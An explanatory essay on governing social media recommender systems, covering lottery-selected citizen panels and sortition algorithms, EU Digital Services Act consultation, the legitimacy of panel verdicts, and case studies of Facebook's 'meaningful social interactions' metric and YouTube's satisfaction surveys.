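Most people ignore the invitation, so organizers hold two lotteries. They invite thousands of people at random, then draw the panel by lot from those who volunteer. Some groups, such as graduates, tend to volunteer more often than others. To correct for this, organizers set *quotas*. For example, a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.

If organizers invite 10,000 people, of whom 30% have a degree, the numbers might look like this:

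| | Invited | Volunteered | Seats | Chance for a volunteer | Chance for an invited person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 3,000 | 240 | 12 | 5% | 0.4% |
| Non-graduates | 7,000 | 160 | 28 | 17.5% | 0.4% |

Non-graduates who volunteer are 3.5 times as likely to get a seat as graduates who do. This gives invited graduates and non-graduates the same average chance of a seat, though it may seem unfair to the graduates in the pool. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that correcting a skewed pool makes exactly equal chances among volunteers impossible. The correction also gives people a reason to lie, since a graduate who hid their degree would raise their chance from 5% to about 17%.

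Quotas correct imbalances only in the traits organizers measure. If 10% of users want much stricter moderation and are five times as likely as others to accept an invitation, they will make up about 36% of the pool. If they have the same mix of ages, sexes and education levels as everyone else, quotas on those traits will still leave them with about 36 of 100 seats. Organizers can add a quota for opinions on moderation, but they need a good survey of the whole population to set it. They are less likely to notice that volunteers trust the company more than other users do, or have more free time on weekends.

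With six or seven quotas, even finding a panel that meets them all is a hard computing problem. Older software added members one at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) tested LEGACY, a widely used program of this kind, on data from ten real panels. On nine of them, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. Certain combinations of traits repeatedly lowered people's chances, so the software may have been excluding some kinds of people from assemblies altogether.

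Their replacement, LEXIMIN, chooses between whole panels. It starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and assigns each a probability, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of a seat has as high a chance as possible. It adds panels until no further panel would help, then does the same for each next-lowest chance in turn. It then draws one panel at random using these probabilities. For a panel of 110 people drawn from 1,727 volunteers, the average chance of a seat was 6.4%. The lowest chance was at most 0.03% under LEGACY and 2.6% under LEXIMIN. Across the ten panels, between 13% and 56% of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than anybody had under LEXIMIN. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organization, had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels.

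*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) points out that LEXIMIN often spreads its lottery over only a few possible panels. Two volunteers might each have a fair chance of a seat but no chance of serving together. The paper's alternative, MAXENTROPY, makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. This gives the same result as drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas, but takes far less time.

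The two programs can give people quite different chances of being selected. For example, seven people might volunteer for a panel of two that must have one woman and one man, one younger and one older.

| Volunteers | Chance each under MAXENTROPY | Chance each under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|
| Two younger women | 43% | 37.5% |
| Three older men | 29% | 25% |
| One older woman | 14% | 25% |
| One younger man | 14% | 25% |

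There are six ways to pair a younger woman with an older man but one way to pair the older woman with the younger man, so MAXENTROPY chooses that pair one time in seven. LEXIMIN chooses it one time in four.

MAXENTROPY worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. Its panels tended to include more varied combinations of traits than LEXIMIN's and were more likely to match the population on traits without quotas. Its results are also harder to predict, which makes bribery harder. De Azevedo and Gölz built a second version that keeps individual chances close to equal and otherwise makes selection as random as possible. It looks like the better choice for an organizer who cares about both equal chances and randomness. None of these programs can select people who never volunteer.

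### What a seat is worth

Choosing participants by a fair lottery matters little if they can't change anything. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* reviewed 80 research papers that called their work participatory and interviewed 12 of the researchers. Most projects consulted people on narrow settings of a system and left the main design decisions to others. Researchers often wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time and money. Some used stand-ins, including software, for the people affected.

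The review's spectrum of participation runs from consultation, through co-production, to projects that participants own. A company that only consulted people would still decide how much weight local news gets in the feed. A panel that owned the project could instead choose a chronological feed with no weights. Critics call it "pseudo-participation" when people only pick from, or comment on, options that someone else has prepared.

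Members of even an ambitious assembly may have little control over its agenda. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate chose its members by lottery, but a governance committee set the agenda and procedures. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* describes how the prime minister named the committee's two chairs, who appointed 13 more members from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities. Citizens had two seats on the committee, which rotated between sessions.

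In 2020 the sociologist Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which an organization uses people's involvement to make a system look more democratic than it is. They also distinguished participation as work, such as labelling data, from participation as consultation and as justice. Someone who rates 200 posts for a company has worked for it but may have had no say in what the ratings are for. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) reports Schuster and Kilov's broader charge that current proposals for democratic AI all rely on undemocratic procedures.

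A company is participation-washing when it claims that users shaped a feed but their views made no difference. If it says "we'll read your comments and then decide," it has misled no one. Adoption rates are poor evidence either way. A company could truthfully report that it adopted 90% of a panel's ten recommendations, even if it had already planned all nine that it followed and rejected the only one that would have cost it money. Recording the company's plans before the panel meets and counting how many of them changed would be more informative.

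*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls for "enforceable participation" in high-risk uses of AI. Paid steering bodies drawn from affected groups would have authority over what developers test and when a system is good enough to launch. Contracts, purchasing rules or regulation would back that authority. This would make a seat much more valuable and the choice of members more contentious.

### What European law asks of platforms

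The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a legal expectation that large platforms will consult the people they affect. It requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to fundamental rights, elections and children, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment must cover recommender systems.

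The law addresses consultation in recital 90, part of its introductory text. According to *Recital DSA 90*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the passage, platforms should test their assumptions with the groups most affected. "Where appropriate", they should involve representatives of users and of other groups their services might affect, along with independent experts and civil society organizations. Suggested methods include surveys, focus groups and round tables. Recitals guide how courts and regulators read a law but don't create duties on their own, and this one doesn't mention votes or following the advice. But its list of people to involve is broad and includes non-users.

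Platforms have done little to show that they meet even this modest expectation. ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) reviewed the reports that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube produced between 2023 and 2025, and concluded that none had engaged meaningfully with civil society. Facebook's 2025 report named topics on which it had collected feedback, such as women's safety, but not what people said or what the company did about it. TikTok mentioned attending RightsCon, a digital rights conference, but not what it had learned. X listed a few civil society groups, but governments and law enforcement dominated its consultations. The platforms also shared no information about algorithms other than those used for automated moderation, so outsiders couldn't have traced feedback to a change in ranking.

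Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* also found no substantive progress on elections and civic debate in the reports published in November 2025. These critics are advocacy organizations that want to be consulted. They were judging what platforms disclosed, and a company might have changed its feed after a meeting without reporting it. But these reports are supposed to let outsiders check this, and a company that had acted on advice would have good reason to say so.

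The invitations that do go out reach some groups far more easily than others. For *Who speaks and who is heard?*, Correia de Carvalho and Griffin (2026) held a workshop with 14 people from civil society, including campaigners, journalists and a content moderators' union, and carried out 21 interviews. Some groups couldn't afford to travel to consultations or do the research that regulators expect. Others lacked contacts in Brussels, or attended but found that their concerns didn't match the regulators' priorities. Participants considered lobbying platforms directly the least useful of six ways to influence how platforms manage risks, and many thought going to court was among the most promising.

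## Why a panel's verdict should count

Suppose a platform invites the right people, and 70 of 100 panel members vote to give local news more weight in the feed. The vote shows what the panel favours, but the other 30 members could still be right. The result will also apply to millions of users who were not on the panel, and they can reasonably ask why they should accept it.

A panel's verdict might count because the procedure was fair, because a group deciding together is likely to be right, or because panel members have studied the question while people scrolling through a feed have not. These arguments suit different questions, and one can hold for a panel even if the others don't.

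### A fair way to disagree

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about what is good. Even someone who had found the correct moral theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone of it, so building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel instead looks for a fair decision process that people can accept without agreeing about morality.

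One possible reason to count a panel's verdict is that its members voted on it. Voting treats people as equals and lets more of them live under rules they chose. It can also bind those who voted against a decision. Someone who wanted more entertainment in the feed can accept losing a fair vote to local news, much as citizens accept a government they didn't vote for. The argument is weaker for a panel, because most users never get to vote. A lottery instead gives them an equal chance of a seat, so the argument depends heavily on who was included in it.

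Aytac's *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* gives another reason to take such decisions away from executives. Ranking affects whose voices are visible in public debate, and people disagree about how much room minority views should get. Aytac argues that no small elite should settle this, whatever it decides, and proposes boards of randomly selected citizens with binding authority over platforms' algorithms.

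Fairness alone can't justify using a panel, so part of the panel's authority must come from its members' ability to weigh arguments. Tossing a coin between two ranking formulas would also treat both sides equally, and it would be much cheaper. But most people would think it a poor way to decide how much local news to show, presumably because the result wouldn't depend on the reasons for either formula.

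A fair procedure can also reach an unjust result. Suppose 80 of 100 panel members vote to show fewer posts in a minority language because they can't read them. Everyone had an equal chance of a seat and every member had an equal vote, yet speakers of that language would lose much of their audience. Wide support for a rule is not enough to justify it. Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal and that people today may be making similar mistakes.

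One remedy is to set limits that no vote can override. Gabriel suggests basing them on human rights, since people from many traditions support these, often for different reasons. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid certain kinds of harm. Rights to goods and services give more guidance but are more disputed. A rights limit might well stop the panel from suppressing a language, but it wouldn't determine whether local news should have a weight of 0.5 or 1.5. Someone also has to decide when a limit applies. An independent body would be a better judge than the company, which could cite rights whenever it disliked a verdict.

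As another check, members could use the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and ask which rule they would choose if they didn't know what language they spoke, or whether they were creators or viewers. People aren't always good at imagining this, but members who did would find the vote against the minority language hard to defend.

### Getting the right answer

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet gave a different reason to trust a group. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, applies when people choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each person must have the same probability of choosing correctly, greater than one half, and whether one person is right must be statistically independent of whether the others are. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the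 probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

For an odd number of jurors, n, the probability of a correct majority is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where k is the number of jurors who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k jurors out of n. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) uses jurors who are each right 60% of the time. The table compares them with jurors who are each right only 40% of the time.

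| Jurors | Majority correct if p = 0.6 | Majority correct if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Adding jurors makes a panel's verdict more reliable only if jurors are more often right than wrong. On a question that misleads most people, a large panel is more likely to be wrong than a single member.

In the handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. Some questions for a panel have a correct answer. Whether a headline misleads readers is largely a matter of fact, since researchers could ask people what they expected from the article and compare their answers with what it contained. The right weight for local news is a harder case. If it is whatever a fair panel chooses, the panel can't be wrong and jury theorems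 don't apply.

The correct answer has to exist before the panel decides, but it doesn't have to be a timeless moral truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard that a society has already constructed is enough. For example, a public broadcaster could ask a panel which of two feeds better serves the aims in the broadcaster's charter, and the panel could answer incorrectly.

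The platform also has to specify whether members should answer for themselves or for the public. Some versions of the theorem cover people who vote in their own interest. If each person is more likely than not to recognize which feed suits them, a majority vote will tend to find the feed that suits most people, but that feed could still be terrible for a few musicians.

Even where a correct answer exists, a panel may not be the best way to find it. A platform that wants to know which of two feeds users will prefer after a month can run an experiment. The argument that juries are accurate is stronger when a correct answer exists but checking every case would cost too much, as it would with a million headlines.

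A secret ballot stops jurors from copying one another's votes, but it doesn't make their judgments independent, because the same briefing can mislead all of them. Suppose the briefing is sound 80% of the time, giving each juror a 70% chance of being right, and misleading the rest of the time, when that chance falls to 20%. Each juror is right 60% of the time overall. But a panel of 101 is right only about 80% of the time, instead of the 98% it would reach if votes were independent, because it is almost always right with a good briefing and almost always wrong with a bad one. A better briefing would help where another thousand members would not, which is one argument for Aytac's proposal that citizen boards hold adversarial proceedings.

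Discussion affects both competence and independence. Members pool what they know, but they also come to rely on the same information and may adopt a confident speaker's mistakes. Suppose eleven independent jurors are each right 60% of the time. If they vote without talking, the majority will be right 75% of the time. If discussion raises each juror's accuracy to 70% and their errors stay independent, the majority will be right 92% of the time. But if they all end up copying one member who is right 70% of the time, the panel will also be right 70% of the time, which is worse than if they hadn't talked, even though each juror is more accurate.

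The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that deliberation usually improves judgment, though it sometimes spreads mistakes. An organizer could take secret votes before and after the discussion to measure how much people's views changed, but this wouldn't show whether those views had become more accurate.

### Considered judgments and clicks

A considered judgment may deserve more weight than a click, even if nobody can identify a correct answer. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that behaviour reflects impulse, social pressure and addiction as well as people's values. Someone who watches videos of strangers arguing until two in the morning leaves the same record whether they enjoyed it or regretted it.

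Gabriel raises two further problems with relying on behaviour. Preferences about other people can be malicious, such as a wish to see someone fail. People also adapt their preferences to what they have. A musician who has never had many listeners may ask little of a recommender but still deserve more.

*Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes Ravi Iyer's distinction between what people's clicks suggest they want and "what they want to want". A panel gives its members time to notice when the two conflict and a chance to explain which they favor.

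However, reflection isn't automatically a better guide. A panel member may sincerely favour serious documentaries on a Saturday morning among strangers and still have good reason to want a comedy after work on Tuesday. A platform that ignored the Tuesday choice would lose information about what people need from it. Edelman and colleagues also point out that any attempt to correct people's preferences requires outside judgments, such as what counts as full information. On a panel, whoever chooses the briefing and the witnesses makes some of those judgments.

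Studying an issue also makes a panel less like the public. Suppose 35% of the public want engagement to count for less, and a panel chosen by lottery starts with the same share. After two weekends of study, 65% of the panel hold that view. If the panel's authority came from being typical of the public, the panel has lost some of that authority.

The usual argument for counting a panel's verdict is that it shows what the public would think if everyone had the same chance to study the issue. A platform could partly test this by running several panels with different organizers and witnesses. If support for a proposal rises to around 65% in all of them, the arguments are probably persuasive, but if it rises to 65% in one and falls to 20% in another, the choice of organizer probably matters more. The platform could also give a short version of the evidence to a random sample of the public and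 see whether their opinions move in the same direction as the panels'.

Even if these tests go well, users could object that they never agreed to be governed by what they would have thought. This seems a fair complaint. Showing users the panel's reasons might address it where a percentage doesn't, because a user who wasn't in the room can read an argument for reducing the weight on engagement and decide whether it is any good.

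### Whether people accept the verdict

A panel has *actual legitimacy* if there are good reasons to accept its authority, and *perceived legitimacy* if people do accept it. A panel could have one without the other. A popular jury might have no real power, while users might distrust a well-run panel because they have never heard of it. Surveys measure only perceived legitimacy, which still matters because people are more likely to comply with decisions from an institution they accept.

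Pan and colleagues showed 93 American Facebook users decisions about contested posts. They attributed each decision at random to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users, and also randomized whether the post had stayed up. Respondents rated the process on a scale spanning 20 points. Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. Juries didn't differ reliably from algorithms or contractors.

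Agreement with the decision mattered much more, shifting ratings by up to 7.4 points and explaining 27% of the variation on its own. The researchers found no clear sign that any process reduced the effect of disagreement, which is discouraging because a legitimate process is supposed to help people accept decisions they dislike.

Some doubts about juries concerned things a platform could change. Three in ten respondents worried that jurors would impose their own views, and about a quarter thought the vetting wouldn't be rigorous enough. The survey described each process only briefly, so respondents had to guess what a jury would be like.

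*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) tested such features directly. In a 2023 survey, 3,000 Americans rated possible panels for deciding whether online content was harmfully misleading. Each person rated 20 panels, imagining that they disagreed with each panel's decision. The table below gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 7. Unless it notes otherwise, the panels voted without discussion and the lay jurors needed no qualifications.

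| Who decides | Members | Perceived legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the subject, such as health professionals | 3 | 4.2 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 3 | 4.1 |
| Professional journalists | 3 | 3.7 |
| Politically balanced lay jury | 3 | 3.6 |
| Nationally representative lay jury | 3 | 3.4 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3 | 3.2 |
| Politically balanced lay jury, with a knowledge test and discussion | 30 | 4.2 |
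| Nationally representative lay jury, with a knowledge test and discussion | 30 | 4.2 |
| Computer algorithm | – | 3.0 |
| Head of the company | – | 2.8 |
| Coin flip | – | 2.8 |

Increasing a lay jury from 3 to 30 members raised its score, but increasing it to 3,000 didn't raise the score further. Requiring jurors to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning also helped, as did letting them discuss the case. With all three improvements, the two best lay juries matched subject experts who didn't discuss the case. Experts who did scored slightly higher, at 4.3. But when respondents had to choose between two panels, they picked the best representative jury 68% of the time it appeared and the experts with discussion 66%, a difference too small to mean much.

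The low score for juries of users is awkward for platforms, because users are the easiest people for them to recruit. The coin flip's score suggests that equal chances alone don't give a decision much authority. Republicans rated the best lay juries above experts who discussed the case, Democrats rated those experts higher, and independents rated the two about equally.

Martel and colleagues didn't show people any decisions, and the earlier Facebook survey suggests that ratings could change considerably once people saw some. Both studies were also about moderating individual posts. A doctor is obviously better than a random user at judging whether a medical claim is misleading, but has no such advantage in deciding how much local news a feed should contain. Neither study covered who should decide that, so the preference for experts may not carry over to ranking objectives.

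### Letting each user choose

Some people would avoid the problem by letting each user choose their own feed. No majority would then outvote anybody, and Arrow's theorem about group rankings wouldn't apply. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, describes someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend is being tested for it. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed keeps recommending articles about the disease. Only the user knows that their interest has ended, so no panel could tell the platform.

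MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky, gives users unusually detailed control over what they see. Jonathan Stray, whose earlier work called for better ways to involve stakeholders, and Renée DiResta introduced it in 2026. Users can set how much of the feed comes from accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, subjects they have shown interest in, and posts popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others. They can also set how much the ranking rewards posts they are likely to engage with and posts that seem constructive. According to DiResta and Kramer's *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (2026), MySky has more than 60,000 daily users.

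On October 13, 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see. Trattner notes that Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals. A user who asks for fewer disaster videos and then watches one can't be sure whether the request or the viewing will count for more. Trattner argues that a topic someone removes for a stated period should stay removed for that period, whatever they click on.

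Other proposals let groups choose together. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that communities could design and publish feeds based on shared values. It also proposes a "daily algorithm ballot", in which users would vote on temporary priorities such as boosting local news. Far more people can take part in a ballot than in a panel, but voters don't have to study anything first, and the outcome depends on who votes. If 100,000 of a platform's 10 million users vote and are evenly split, a campaign that brings in a few thousand more voters can decide the result.

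Individual control suits matters of taste, but few people use it, so someone still has to choose good defaults. DiResta and Kramer themselves emphasize the power of defaults, and Trattner writes that better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the menu. MySky's user numbers show that some people want this much control, but those people sought it out.

Someone also has to define what each control does. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, MySky's measure of constructiveness scores posts higher for qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and respect, and lower for scapegoating and moral outrage. Users can adjust the measure's weight with a slider, but this doesn't change how constructiveness is defined. A campaigner who thinks outrage is the right response to an injustice might want a different definition. A panel could help write the definition, or at least test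 it on real posts.

One person's feed also affects other people. If 10,000 listeners each turn down unfamiliar music, each might miss one good song a month, while new musicians lose most of their audience. In politics, someone who chooses a calm and varied feed still lives under a government elected by people who chose differently. Aytac argues that a feed that only mirrors users' existing preferences isn't neutral, because it gives less visibility to minority views that might have persuaded people.

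It would therefore make sense to let users override panel decisions that mainly affect themselves, but not those that protect other people. If a panel sets the default weight for local news at 1.5, a user who lowers it to zero mostly changes their own reading. But if a panel decides that the feed should stop promoting unproven accusations against private individuals, letting users switch that rule off would send the accusations to the people most eager to read them, and the accused would have no say.

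## What happens once the measure runs on a platform

A measure can pass every test before launch and still go wrong afterwards, because people change what they do once it affects what gets seen. Suppose a platform wants to encourage friendly conversation and uses the number of comments as a proxy. For every 1,000 comments that people wrote in the month before launch, the figures a year later might look like this:

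| | Before launch | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in friendly conversations | 800 | 700 |
| Comments in arguments | 200 | 800 |
| All comments (the metric) | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The metric has risen by 50%, while friendly conversation has fallen by an eighth. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

### How a metric drifts

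A company can use a metric to train its models, rank posts and decide which product changes to launch. Launch decisions are the least visible of these uses, but their effects add up. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) quotes a YouTube vice president recalling that in 2016 engineers found around 150 improvements in watch time, some as small as 0.2%. Compounded, 150 gains of 0.2% come to 35%. If each change also caused a 0.1% loss in something nobody measured, the total loss would be 14%, and no single test would have revealed it.

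The comment count in the table could have drifted for several reasons, which need different remedies. It was a poor proxy from the start, since a fifth of the comments came from arguments. Ranking posts by predicted comments would spread the posts that start arguments even if nobody wrote anything new. Engineers could improve the proxy, for example by counting only comments that raters or a classifier judge friendly.

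Creators also adapt to the measure. A local radio station might notice that asking which town has the worst drivers gets more comments than its traffic news, and start asking similar questions every day. Real people write the comments, so the station isn't cheating, and the platform has to change what it rewards if it wants the station to behave differently.

People can also game a recommender deliberately, for example by having hundreds of fake accounts comment on a post so that the recommender treats it as popular. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* (Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri, 2023) describes networks of fake accounts that pushed political messages in Libya and Sudan. Removing such accounts helps against this kind of manipulation but doesn't address the case of the radio station.

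The prediction models also change, because engineers retrain them on what people do in the new feed. If the feed contains more arguments, retraining gives the models more examples for predicting who will join one.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed is unusually well documented because of leaked documents. In December 2017, Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) argued that passive scrolling could make people feel worse, while interacting with people they cared about could be good for them. The next month, as Fortune (2018) reported, Mark Zuckerberg announced that product teams would switch from helping users find relevant content to encouraging "more meaningful social interactions", or MSI. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

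The company also had a business reason. Users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that the company drew up the new plan quickly that December. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz (2021), describes an internal training video in which an employee gave both reasons, saying that the company had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies with too much video and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

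Users had some influence on the metric. Facebook told investors that for years it had asked a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen, on or off the platform. It planned to count the interactions that people reported as meaningful. In Stray's reconstruction of the system, a model then used past behaviour and the content of posts to predict which posts would lead to such interactions.

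Internally, however, the company tracked its success by giving points to users' actions. A like earned 1 point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5. CBS News reported 15 points for a comment, and Hagey and Horwitz reported 30 for a "significant" one. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how the people were connected. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) puts the multiplier for people who weren't friends at between 0.3 and 0.5.

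One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. At 5 points a share and 15 a comment, the post would earn 305,000 points, the same as 305,000 likes. Even at the lowest multiplier, for interactions between strangers, it would have earned 91,500. The panel had answered a question about meaning, but the points were based on actions, so a comment that insulted someone could earn as much as one that consoled them.

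### What the change did

The change worked by the company's own business measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, time spent fell as predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and daily user numbers mostly improved. Posts from close friends and family were also more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many felt the quality of their feeds had fallen. In the autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that its most divisive posts were the ones that spread, and that its staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that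 harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

These witnesses had their own interests. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may want to blame an algorithm. But Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new system favoured.

It is harder to tell whether the change made society more hostile. Germano and colleagues built a model in which a news item's popularity is its clicks plus η times its "highlights", such as likes and shares. Suppose a moderate article gets 100 clicks and 5 shares, while an extreme one gets 60 clicks and 20 shares. The extreme article ranks first only if η is above about 2.7. Whichever article ranks first then attracts more clicks, which helps it stay there. In the model, people with extreme views are more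 likely to share what they agree with, so raising η increases both engagement and polarization.

Germano and colleagues then compared survey respondents in Italy and the United States before and after the 2018 change. People who got political information online, particularly from Facebook, became more likely to report extreme positions and more hostile to the other side than people who didn't. People weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the difference may have other causes. In a draft paper, *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw (2025) finds that a 2018 Facebook update increased engagement with like-minded news and favoured unreliable mainstream outlets over reliable ones.

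A randomized experiment before the 2020 election found a smaller effect. Removing reshared posts from people's feeds greatly reduced the political content they saw from untrustworthy sources but didn't measurably change their attitudes, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*. The results may be compatible, because an experiment on some users' feeds can't show what happens when every publisher and party adjusts to a new formula. Germano and colleagues' estimates also suggest that the effect on extreme views took time to appear.

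### Fixes and the company's defence

Some Facebook employees tried to fix the metric. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither follow nor are friends with the original author. Colleagues later focused on "downstream MSI", which boosted posts likely to get comments and shares as people passed them on. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

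Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but Stepanov wrote in a memo, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI two years earlier to improve well-being, and was now prepared to reject a fix for harm that MSI had helped cause if the fix materially lowered MSI.

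In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri cite press reports that people visited the platform 0.18% less often when Facebook removed those predictions from the ranking of political posts. Angry reactions fell by more than half, and bullying, inaccurate information and graphic content also declined.

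Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, many of which were older than the company. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization in some way, and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) responded to the newspaper's whole series. He denied that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research, and argued that some proposed fixes have trade-offs worse than the problem.

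Facebook did change the ranking of civic, health and eventually political posts, which partly supports Clegg. But his reply is general and doesn't discuss the points system, the 2018 surveys or the proposal that Zuckerberg resisted. Three years also passed between those surveys and the announcement about political content.

### What a standing panel could have caught

Users supplied evidence for MSI but had little control over it. Facebook (2021) said it surveyed people to make sure its ranking values reflected what they found meaningful. Stray found no record that the company had consulted the people who were supposed to benefit, and no public evaluation of the results. Nothing suggests that panel members helped choose the goal or set the points.

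A standing panel, whose members answer regularly and see what the company does with their answers, could have checked whether the points still measured what people meant. In the comments example, panel members might judge 100 random comments each month. They would have found that about 80 came from friendly conversations before launch and 47 did a year later, a drop much too large to be chance, while the metric kept rising.

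Facebook's own surveys showed the fall in quality within months, so the company didn't need a new panel to detect it. A panel that published its findings would mainly have informed people outside the company, who could have asked about the problem in 2018 instead of waiting for a leak in 2021.

A panel of users alone would still have missed a lot. A reader in Warsaw might notice that politics had become nastier but couldn't know that a party's media team had changed its posts on purpose. Publishers and parties knew, so a panel overseeing a feed needs some of them as members or regular witnesses, even though they have a stake in the outcome.

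### YouTube's surveys

YouTube first ranked videos largely by how many views they would get. From 2011 Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president, pressed the company to use watch time instead. He reasoned that someone who watches seven minutes of a ten-minute video is happier than someone who watches all of a one-minute video. But people can watch for longer than they would like, and Google later acknowledged that longer viewing doesn't always mean a positive experience.

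According to Stray, YouTube began around 2015 to ask users whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations, and used the answers to adjust the system. A creator can't raise such a score just by provoking an argument, which makes it harder to distort than Facebook's points. The score can still reward a video that pleases viewers by telling them something false. A 2019 technical paper by YouTube engineers also counted likes among its "satisfaction objectives", so some of the measure still came from behaviour.

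Neither company disclosed how much its new measure had improved or whether people's lives had improved. Both measured only individuals' own experience. YouTube's approach has nevertheless become common. By 2026, both Kuaishou and Facebook's short-video service were using predicted survey answers in their rankings.

### What people endorse and what they click

Economists distinguish between *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want, and *revealed preferences*, which are what their choices suggest they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examined both among 20 Americans aged 19 to 24.

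Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts from the same categories, according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them more. One participant had liked a conspiracy post and then received many similar posts they didn't want.

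In an interview, each participant acted as a recommender's designer and ranked posts for a fictional young activist, independent or conservative. Their feeds put trustworthy sources near the top. The feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than random feeds did, but had about as much political variety. This is some evidence against the worry that people who choose their own feed will shut out opposing views.

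The study can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded four people who didn't have one. Their test for a gap was also loose, since it included anyone who engaged with a low-quality category after giving it one coin or none. An equal split would give each post 1.25 coins, so a single coin is hardly a rejection. People may also choose more virtuous news for a fictional stranger than for themselves.

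These results support using stated preferences to check what clicks seem to show, but they don't support ignoring clicks, because people might not read a feed based only on stated preferences.

### When a better objective costs money

Companies sometimes accept a loss of attention. Facebook told investors that changes to video and other updates had reduced time on the platform by about 5% at the end of 2017, or 50 million hours a day. YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. Three weeks later watch time was down half a percent, but after three months it had recovered and risen further. YouTube would have cancelled the policy if it had looked only at watch time after three weeks.

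These examples come from the companies' own executives, who had reason to pick flattering ones. Companies dropped other changes. In 2020 the journalists Roose, Isaac and Frenkel reported that Facebook had abandoned an effort to show fewer posts that users considered "bad for the world", because it made people use the platform less.

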